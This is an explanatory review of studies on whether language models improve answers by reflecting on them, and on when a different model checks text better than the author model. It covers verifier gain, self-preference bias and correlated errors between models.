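The equation is sound, but it describes a reasoner with unlimited computation, and a language model does only a limited amount before it answers. If the briefing gives a fare of 70 euros and other costs of 165, the total must be 235, and new information would remove no uncertainty. A model might still write 225 and correct it when it adds the numbers again. The argument therefore limits reflection only when the model never learned the facts it needs. Reflection may still help it draw a conclusion it missed or use a fact it learned but overlooked. Chain-of-Verification used such overlooked facts by having the model answer a separate question about where each listed politician was born.

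*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, a master's thesis, gives an example of reflection improving answers without new evidence. Small open models answered questions that required them to combine facts from several passages. The model first chose an answer without writing any reasoning, then commented on that choice, and finally decided between the options, with the same passages at every step. Asked which of two magazines started first, one model initially chose *First for Women*. It then compared the dates in the passages, 1844 and 1989, and correctly switched to *Arthur's Magazine*. The three steps gave better results than either direct answers or prompting the model to reason step by step.

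The human results are another problem for a purely informational explanation. Tao and colleagues report that people improved when they revised their own answers, even though they also received no outside information. Perhaps they had read the question too quickly the first time. A lack of new information therefore does not by itself prevent improvement.

The paper also measures "information gain" in bits, but this is not independent evidence for the argument. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that gave the correct answer before and after revision, and MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the squared errors, the measures are:

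- gain in mathematics = log₂(p₂ / p₁)
- gain on film ratings = ½ log₂(MSE₁ / MSE₂)

Claude's film ratings, for example, give ½ log₂(1.594 / 2.058), or about −0.18 bits. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers only restate the changes in accuracy and squared error on a common scale. True mutual information, which the paper uses to define the gain, can't be negative. Reflection did not help on the tasks tested, but the experiments don't rule out that it could help on others.

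### Tests in which reflection helped

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found gains on a wider range of tasks. They had five models from the Mistral, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini families answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark, including difficult reasoning questions, expert-level exam questions and word games.

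The gains were largest on logic puzzles that involve finding true and false values that satisfy a formula. A model can check a proposed answer to these puzzles line by line. The table compares them with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. All figures are shares of the whole test.

| Model | Puzzles: right at first | Corrected | Made wrong | Exam: right at first | Corrected | Made wrong |
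|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 14.5% | 0.4% | 13.5% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

Gemini Pro in the table is Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.

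On the puzzles, the models corrected many wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones. The exam results are less reassuring. DeepSeek improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, but after reflection it got wrong 63% of the questions it had first answered correctly (8.5 of the original 13.5 points). Its score still rose because most of its initial answers were wrong, which left more room for gains than losses. Gemini gained only 1.2 points, although about 20% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

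Revising too much can also lower the score. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, few answers switched between right and wrong when models revised their choices on a multiple-choice test of ambiguous sentences. The number of changes depends on the model and the task as well as on whether the answers need changing.

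Stav and colleagues did not compare revising an answer with answering again from scratch using the same amount of computation. Their results show that a second pass can help, but not that reading the earlier answer caused the improvement. Tao and colleagues included fresh answers in their comparison, and most of the apparent benefit of reading the earlier answer disappeared. An experiment on generated context similarly needs to compare a reviewed briefing with a newly written one.

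Revision can also appear to improve accuracy because the marking program could not read some of the first answers. The program usually marks a response wrong if the model runs out of space before stating its answer. Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are right and 10 others are unreadable. If revision turns eight of those 10 into readable, correct answers, accuracy rises to 68%, even if the model's reasoning had already reached the right result in all eight.

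Chen and colleagues measured this effect by dividing the change in accuracy into three parts:

- total change = change among answers readable both times + gain from newly readable answers − loss from newly unreadable answers

The experiments covered 29 combinations of model and task, using models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the score was affected more by answers becoming readable or unreadable than by changes among readable answers. Changing the prompt could turn an apparent loss from reflection into an apparent gain.

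The researchers then took the reasoning the models had already written and forced each model to finish with a readable answer. In a typical combination, this removed 71% of the difference between the apparent effect and the effect on answers that were readable both times. The remaining difference may have come from real changes in the answer or from the new request to state one.

In a smaller test with two much larger models, the net change among readable answers after revision was zero in all five combinations, although revision appeared to raise accuracy by up to 27.5 points. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their answers more often, frequently for the worse.

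Some gains in earlier studies may therefore come from better presentation. Finishing an incomplete briefing is useful, but a system could do that with less computation by allowing a longer first version.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

An answer is consistent if it stays the same when the model runs again or when someone rephrases the request. One measure of consistency is the share of runs that give the most common answer, while accuracy is the share that give the correct answer.

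Suppose a model calculates the cost of the Lisbon trip ten times from the briefing that understates the return fare. The correct total is 235 euros. In five runs, the model ignores the briefing and uses the right fare, which it learned in training. In three it uses the briefing's fare, and in two it adds the numbers wrongly. It then checks each total against the briefing and revises it:

| Total given | First answers | Answers after reflection |
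|---|---|---|
| 235 euros (correct) | 5 | 2 |
| 195 euros (wrong) | 3 | 8 |
| 205 euros (wrong) | 2 | 0 |

Consistency rises from 50% to 80%, while accuracy falls from 50% to 20%. Reflection has corrected the arithmetic but has also made more answers match the wrong fare. Conversely, if all ten runs wrongly give 195 euros and reflection corrects five of them, accuracy rises from 0% to 50% and consistency falls from 100% to 50%.

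When a question has only one right answer, high accuracy guarantees consistency, because if 90% of runs are correct, at least 90% must agree. But 90% of runs can also agree on a wrong answer, so a reviewer can't tell from agreement alone whether the answer is right.

Some of the experiments measured both accuracy and consistency, or something close to them. Tao and colleagues compared five models' explanations in mathematics before and after reflection, using embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. After reflection, each model's explanations were closer to the average of those it gave when answering afresh, but accuracy hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1's explanations moved furthest toward that average, and its accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

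People's answers became more consistent and more accurate. Their agreement on film ratings rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and it also rose on the other two tasks. Some had seen another person's answer before revising, which may have made their answers more alike. With the two GPT-5 models, overall accuracy varied more from run to run after reflection, and average accuracy fell slightly. This variation is only a rough measure of consistency, since a model can get the same number of questions right each time while giving different answers.

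*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models became less uncertain over successive rounds of self-correction. A model can become more certain of a mistake, so the paper also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are correct, the calibration error is 0.20. This error also fell with self-correction, which is better evidence that the added confidence was justified. However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still often wrong, for example if it is 50% confident in every answer and half of them are correct.

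### An attempt to make answers more stable

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's answers dependable enough for industrial work, such as diagnosing faults in heating and cooling systems. They define epistemic stability as the degree to which a procedure gives consistent, repeatable and defensible results across runs. They ran each of five methods 100 times with a version of GPT-5, but tested each method on only one fixed task.

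In each run, the same model rated the new method's answer as better than, the same as or worse than an ordinary answer. These ratings concern quality and don't show whether the 100 answers agreed with one another, so the experiment did not measure stability directly.

| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again until two successive answers are similar | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Extract the facts from the request, then write from them | 34% | 25% | 41% |
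| Divide the work among four agents | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Add descriptions of the equipment | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a glossary of technical terms | 77% | 22% | 1% |

Adding equipment descriptions or a glossary gives the model new information, so those results don't measure the effect of reflection alone. The equipment descriptions even explained what a jammed valve would do, which was close to the diagnosis the task required.

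The first method comes closest to testing consistency. The model answered the same request up to five times, stopping when it rated two successive answers at least 0.85 similar on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge preferred the final answer to the first in 75 cases and the first in seven. Such a large difference is surprising because both answers came from the same prompt.

Stopping when two answers are similar may favor a more typical answer, but the judge's prompt could also explain the ratings. It labeled the answers being compared "Control" and "Method", which may have biased the judge toward the method. The researchers say they randomized the order of the answers, but that would not hide the labels. The ratings for all five methods may therefore be too high.

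The similarity score was also a poor check on completeness. Two answers can match in structure and tone but differ in something the user needs. For example, some pairs of project plans passed even though only one of the two plans included setting up the system for testing and releasing software.

The second method had the worst results. The model extracted a list of facts from a request for a software project plan, then wrote the plan from that list. Of its results, 41% were worse, which Freeman and colleagues attribute to the loss of the original request. They say the plans omitted monitoring, documentation and security work. A revised version supplied the request as a checklist, and its plans were better in eight of ten trials and worse in one.

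The paper's appendix casts doubt on this explanation, because the prompt it gives for the first version already includes the original request. If the researchers used that prompt, the revised version added only a stronger instruction to follow the request. The request also never mentions monitoring or documentation, so the ordinary answers may have looked more complete because the model added those tasks itself. The result is a reason for caution about extracting facts from a request, but it doesn't establish what went wrong.

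Freeman and colleagues also replaced the first method's repeated answers with self-review, in which the model had to find exactly three flaws in its draft and correct them. The judge preferred the revised plan in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have counted matters of style as flaws to reach three.

### The reviewer's judgment can change too

A reviewer may judge the same context and answer differently when its instructions change. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* by varying only the language of the judging instructions. Ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered questions and then judged whether their own answers were correct, following instructions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi.

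The researchers measured confidence from the scores that a model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word. If those scores are t and f, then:

- confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − f)))

Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5. The model did not reason before judging, and the words "True" and "False" stayed in English in every version.

One question asked when the Great Fire of London took place. The model answered correctly, in French, that it lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its confidence in this answer depended heavily on the language of the instructions:

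| Language of the instructions | Confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|
| English | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 |
| Korean | 0.18 |
| Japanese | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.0001 |
| Hindi | 0.00000003 |

A reviewer that accepted answers with confidence above 0.5 would accept this one in two languages and reject it in four. But Yeom and colleagues chose this example because its confidence scores had the widest range among 109 answers whose labels they had checked. Another correct answer, about a fairy in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, had a confidence of at least 0.999 in every language.

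On average, changing the language of the instructions altered the calibration error by up to 0.04. It had less effect on how well the models ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The average calibration error was large, between 0.27 and 0.37 depending on the set of questions. Even in the best language, these confidence scores would therefore be a poor basis for deciding what to correct. Larger models, or models that reason before judging, might be more reliable.

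Running a reviewer with several versions of its instructions can show that its judgment is unstable, but a majority vote across the versions can still be wrong. The reviewer's confidence in a wrong answer to a biology question was 0.002 with French instructions, 0.68 with Chinese ones, and at least 0.99 with the other four languages. With a threshold of 0.5, a majority vote across the six languages would have accepted this answer and rejected the correct date of the Great Fire.

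## When does a different model check better than the same one?

A different model usually checks a text better than the model that wrote it when the reviewer is at least as good at the task and tends to make different mistakes. A weaker reviewer can make a good text worse. Some of the benefit that people credit to a second model may come from reviewing the text in a new conversation.

Replacing the reviewer can change three things at once:

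- *Knowledge and habits.* A different model had different training, so it may know a fact that the author model got wrong, or question an assumption that the author model usually makes.
- *Ability.* The new reviewer may be better or worse at the task, whoever wrote the text.
- *The conversation.* Self-review often takes place in the conversation that produced the text. A different model usually receives only the text, and perhaps the request.

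Suppose the author model rereads its Lisbon briefing in the original conversation and doesn't notice that the fare is wrong, but a different model does. The second model may have learned the right fare, or it may be better at checking in general. It may also have been helped by not seeing the earlier messages that used the 30-euro figure. Having the author model review the briefing in a new conversation would test the last explanation. Comparing reviewers of equal ability would help to separate the other two, but few experiments include both tests.

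### Leaving the conversation that produced the text

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the effect of the conversation by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version the mistake appeared in the user's message. In the other it appeared at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui calls the difference a blind spot:

- blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake / accuracy after the user's mistake)

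A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the mistake is the user's and 21% when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often correct the mistake but didn't without the added word. However, they were not asked to check for mistakes, and an explicit request might also have helped.

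In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for software problems and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers measured how often a correct patch received a higher rating than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the user presented the patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated it in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply. Rating in the same conversation raised the ratings of incorrect patches the most. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, so moving the text to a new conversation seems to matter more than hiding who wrote it.

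The benefit is less clear for longer documents. *Cross-Context Review* compared sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with planted errors. Like Xu and colleagues, Song used F1 scores. The formula combines precision, the share of reported problems that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the reviewer reports:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

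If a text contains five errors and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which are real, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%.

Fresh-session review scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. In the paper's first version, Song reported a clear advantage for the fresh session. In the corrected version, Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified and noted that fresh-session review ranked first in only one of three runs.

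Review in a fresh session beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. But the prompt for the second review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. Repeating a review in the same conversation looks unpromising, but these results don't show that a single self-review in the original session is much worse than one in a fresh session.

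### What a fresh session can't fix

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier messages but doesn't change what the model knows. When Tsui showed models their own naturally occurring errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors. They probably missed some of the others because they had never learned the relevant facts or methods.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same problem in medical questions about images. Six fairly small models each judged wrong answers from all six, in new sessions and without being told which model wrote each one. All six accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was in general and how easily reviewers accepted each model's errors.

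The odds that a reviewer accepted an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the error was its own than when another model made a comparable one. If a reviewer accepts half of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%. Hiding the wrong answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much, because in 79.0% of cases it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer.

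This could be because a model's own errors come from questions it got wrong, and a model that can't answer a question may also be a poor judge of other answers to it. It could also mean that models favor their own text, but the first explanation is simpler.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by repeating four earlier experiments with an extra control. A judge model first chose between its own inferior answer and a better one. The researchers then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question:

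- self-preference = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

On a set of open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Across all the experiments, controlling for this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some models still favored their own text after this control. Gemma 2 9B's self-preference, for example, fell from 43.5 points to 22.9.

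These were choices between two answers, not reviews of a single text, but they suggest the problem is mostly missing knowledge or ability, which a new conversation can't supply.

The same model can sometimes check better when it is asked a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had a model reduce the disagreement between two answers to one visible detail, then look for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This test reversed the model's approval of 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The test works only if the evidence is in the image.

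### Verifier gain

A reviewer that accepts everything will approve every correct answer and every wrong one. To measure whether a reviewer separates them usefully, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define *verifier gain*. Let a be the share of answers that are correct before any checking, t the share of correct answers that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

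- share of accepted answers that are correct = a × t / (a × t + (1 − a) × f)
- verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − a

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 13 percentage points. If the reviewer accepted only 20% of the wrong answers, it would accept 8 of them, and 87% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 27 points.

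The formula estimates the gain from having the author model keep writing new answers until the reviewer accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predictions matched the actual gains more closely with ten attempts than with three.

Verifier gain leaves out the number of attempts. A reviewer that accepts 9% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones also has a gain of 13 points, but it rejects almost everything, so the author model would need about ten times as many attempts. The formula also pools all the problems. If an author model gets a particular fact wrong every time, new attempts will never produce a correct version for the reviewer to accept.

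### Checks within and across model families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted models from the same series, such as Qwen3, as a family, but treated versions before and after instruction or reasoning training as separate families. Each reviewer saw a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt called the answer a student's, even when the reviewer had written it. Models reviewed their own answers without seeing the original conversation, so it can't explain the differences between self-review and cross-model review.

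Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked other models in the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Better problem solvers judged more answers correctly overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

The researchers measured similarity by comparing embeddings of the models' solutions. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Across families, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller verifier gain. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern. Whether a model solves problems differently therefore matters more than whether it comes from a different company, and models from different companies can still share many errors.

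Reasoning training made models better at checking answers from other model families but not at checking their own. In a comparison of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after such training, the trained models solved more problems and had larger verifier gains when checking other families' answers. When they checked their own answers, they accepted more of the wrong ones and had smaller verifier gains.

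One explanation is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, and a second check has less to add if the first one was thorough. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases are a rough sign of checking, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything.

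Part of the advantage of cross-family review may come from checking weaker work rather than from the difference in family. The researchers averaged each reviewer's results over all the answering models in a category. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the answers it checks from other families include those of much weaker models. Accuracy can rise by at most 10 points if 90% of answers are already correct, but by up to 60 if only 40% are. Weak models' solutions may also look less like a strong model's, which would affect the similarity results too.

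In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They found that reviewers caught fewer of a model's errors when that model was stronger. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models, the performance gap between the smaller and the larger model shrank by 75.7%.

A more capable model was not always a better reviewer. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems also checked answers better, but on the easiest problems this relationship was weak. When the model that wrote the answers was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o sometimes had no advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B because neither produced much gain. These models are now old, but the result suggests testing a reviewer on mistakes made by the model it will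 check, since success on a weaker model's mistakes may not carry over.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

A completed Sudoku is easy to check, because each row, column and box must contain every digit from 1 to 9, but finding the missing digits can take much longer. Logic puzzles like those in the experiment by Stav and colleagues are also easier to check than to solve. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than on their other tasks.

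Matrix multiplication did not show the same benefit. A reviewer would normally have to repeat the multiplication, so checking takes about as much work as solving.

Gains were also smaller on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. A reviewer needs to know a country's capital to judge whether an answer names the right city, because the answer itself contains little that could reveal a mistake. The same is true of the fare in the Lisbon briefing.

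*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found a similar contrast in self-review. Some models clearly did better on a set of science reasoning questions when they checked their own answers, but on questions where a fluent answer could be false, the results varied with the model and the prompt. The paper suggests, only as an interpretation, that self-review may catch weak reasoning but miss a well-written falsehood.

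A different model can help with factual recall if it happens to know more about the subject. Giving the reviewer the right document is more dependable, and the reviewer can then be the same model that wrote the text.

### A stronger reviewer or a more independent one?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of two models on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer read the problem and the program and returned a final version without running it. Hidden tests then showed whether the final program worked:

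| Author model | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review improved GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5's review made Claude's worse. Claude corrected 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke five that had worked, while GPT-5.5 corrected three of Claude's and broke 13. No combination did better than Claude working alone. GPT-5.5 gained almost 13 points by reviewing its own programs, so self-review was also useful when the author had left many errors to find.

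These results suggest that a checker's ability matters more than its independence. They agree with the experiment by Tao and colleagues, in which the model that improved other models' mathematics answers was the most accurate one. But Xiang and colleagues used only two models, of unequal ability, so they could not completely separate the two effects.

The instructions may have contributed to the harm. The reviewer had to write out a complete program even when the draft was correct, which made unnecessary changes easy. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. A reviewer that first decided whether the draft needed changing, as in PreFlect, might have broken fewer programs.

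More work by the reviewer can matter as much as a stronger model. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches by other AI agents, 55 of them wrong. All the patches had passed a set of ordinary tests, so their mistakes were hard to find. The reviewers could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong patches that each reviewer accepted:

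| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (largest) | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 (smallest) | 78% | 51% |

At high effort, the smallest model accepted fewer wrong patches than Opus, the largest, did at low effort. But it rejected four of the 35 correct patches, compared with two for Opus.

If one patch in six is wrong before review, about 83% are correct. Of the patches Opus accepts at high effort, 91% would be correct, a verifier gain of about eight points. The true gain is uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes could therefore have been reasonable.

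Opus also seemed to remember the official solutions to many of these problems. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its review relied on one of these memories and 46% otherwise. Harder patches could explain the difference, but it is still a reason to be careful when a reviewer treats a memory as evidence.

A different model can also be stricter without being better at finding errors. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models review one another's code. Each wrong program rested on false assumptions and was paired with a correct program by the same author for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. Three strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. The reviewers accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in only 4% to 19% of pairs. Replacing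 a lenient reviewer with a strict one would therefore catch more errors mainly by rejecting more programs, both correct and wrong.

Using two reviewers can protect against one that is too lenient, and is most useful when nobody knows in advance which one to trust. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which several models checked attempts to prove an open mathematical result. On three of twelve occasions, Gemini approved a false proof that GPT rejected. The paper credits the disagreement between them for catching these errors, but GPT alone would have stopped all three proofs, since no reviewer except Gemini approved anything.

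### One more review of the same text

Song reused the texts from *Cross-Context Review* to compare a different model with a fresh session of the author model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the texts and planted five errors in each. Of 900 reviews, three of each text under each of the ten conditions, Song excluded 30 with doubtful records and 14 that had failed. The remaining reviews gave these averages:

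| Reviewer | Saw the request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | No | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, original session | Yes | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
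| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Yes | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in original session | Yes | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4's best score was 3.7 points higher than Claude's when Claude reviewed in a fresh session without seeing the request, but the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 had seen the request in that comparison. When neither reviewer saw it, the gap was 3.5 points and still not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the other models, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session. Song concludes that a reviewer's ability may matter more than its independence, but the data are inconclusive.

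Using a different model helped most clearly when Song combined two reviews. A fresh-session review and a GPT-5.4 review, both done without the request, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), significantly more than the 64 (42.7%) found by two fresh-session reviews. In the mixed pair, the fresh-session review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 in common, so the GPT-5.4 review alone found as many errors as two fresh-session reviews.

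On the 29 texts with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not significant. The second model may have helped because it was different or because it was better at finding these errors. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### Code, documents and false alarms

The best reviewer depended on the type of text. On code, fresh-session review had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, fresh-session review scored 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% with the request and 40.7% without it. On tutorials, every cross-model condition beat every same-model condition, even when the reviewer was the weakest model. Ability alone is hard-pressed to explain this, so a different model's knowledge or habits may have helped.

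A briefing is more like a tutorial than like code, so this result may apply to generated context. But there were only ten tutorials, and Song did not test whether the differences between types of text were statistically significant.

GPT-5.4 was better at finding false facts than missing material. When given the request, it found 58% of planted factual errors but only 21% of planted omissions. Fresh-session review found 48% and 19%, respectively. Neither reviewer would reliably catch a briefing that left out "no museums".

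Most reported problems did not match a planted error. Even for the most precise reviewer, only 35.1% of reports did. The study counted all other reports as false alarms, but some may have identified real faults that nobody had planted.

A different model can also raise its own false alarms. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 false alarms by the other models and attributed 187 of them to gaps or biases in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a tool or feature as nonexistent. A model trained before a railway opened a new route might similarly delete a correct train from the Lisbon briefing. The reviewer should look up an unfamiliar item before removing it.

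### How far to trust the comparison

Song lists several problems with the data. The records of Claude's reviews do not include its original output, so nobody can check them fully. The three runs of fresh-session review also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song combined, a mixed pair found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and two fresh-session reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The headline figures come from the upper end of both ranges.

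A program decided whether each reported problem matched a planted error, based on the problem's location, keywords and type. A matching line number alone was enough, so a reviewer could get credit for pointing to the right line for the wrong reason. Song did not check the matches by hand.

Language may also have affected the scores. The texts and error descriptions were in Korean, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh-session reviews in English, so the program could have missed correct findings because the keywords didn't match. The mismatch might matter more in tutorials than in code, where line numbers identify many errors. Language can't explain the whole difference, because Claude's other reviews in that run were mostly in Korean and also scored poorly on tutorials.

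The planted errors were also unusual because Claude made them deliberately, so it could presumably recognise many of them. A mistake that comes from something the author model learned incorrectly would be harder for that model to find in a fresh session, and a different model could have a larger advantage in finding it.

Two further checks gave mixed results. On 12 news articles with 43 known errors, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of them over three reviews of each article, compared with 55.8% for fresh-session review. On ReaLMistake, an existing collection of errors in models' answers, the share of errors found was only 0.5 percentage points higher with a different reviewer added than with two reviews by the same model, which was not a detectable difference. That test used older models, and reviewers judged only whether an entire answer contained an error.

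### From answers and documents to context

Lu and colleagues checked answers to problems, and Song checked finished programs and documents. Neither study gave the reviewed text to another model to use in answering, so their results apply to checking context only under certain conditions.

One verdict on a whole briefing may not be useful, because a briefing contains many claims. If each of 20 independent claims has a 95% chance of being correct, only 36% of briefings will contain no errors. Rejecting the rest and asking for new ones would discard much correct information.

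Checking each claim separately avoids this, but when most claims are correct, the reviewer can reject more correct claims than wrong ones. Suppose 95 of 100 claims are correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of correct claims and 50% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. On average, it rejects 9.5 correct claims and 2.5 wrong ones, which raises the share of correct claims only from 95% to 97%. If the system deletes everything the reviewer rejects, losing the correct claims may hurt the answer more than removing the wrong ones helps.

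The reviewer must replace wrong claims correctly and leave most correct ones alone. High recall on planted errors doesn't show that it can do either. Seeing the request did not clearly improve scores in Song's study, but most of the planted errors may have been visible in the text alone. A reviewer would need the request to notice a missing condition such as "no museums".

The correction also has to change what the answering model does. The choice of reviewer may affect this, though neither study tested it. If the same model reviews and answers, it may catch errors that it would sometimes have ignored anyway when answering. A reviewer that differs from both the author model and the answering model could catch a wrong fare that both would accept.

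Song proposes an experiment that separately varies the author, the reviewer and the reviewer's access to the conversation. To apply it to checking context, researchers would also have to measure how the review affects later answers.

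## How often do two models make the same mistake?

Two models make the same mistake more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when different companies built them. In one large experiment, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of the false claims they read, compared with the 9% that independent errors would have produced. A reviewer will miss the mistakes it shares with the author model. If both learned the same outdated rail fare, the reviewer will approve the 30-euro fare in the Lisbon briefing.

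### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a text. If their misses are independent, 9% of the errors (30% of 30%) get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, more than 9% do.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of errors that each reviewer misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. By definition, ρ is the amount by which joint misses exceed the independent rate, divided by the two standard deviations:

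- ρ = (share both miss − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging gives:

- share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and the correlation between their misses is 0.25, both miss about 14% of errors (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7). With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 30%, and the second check adds nothing.

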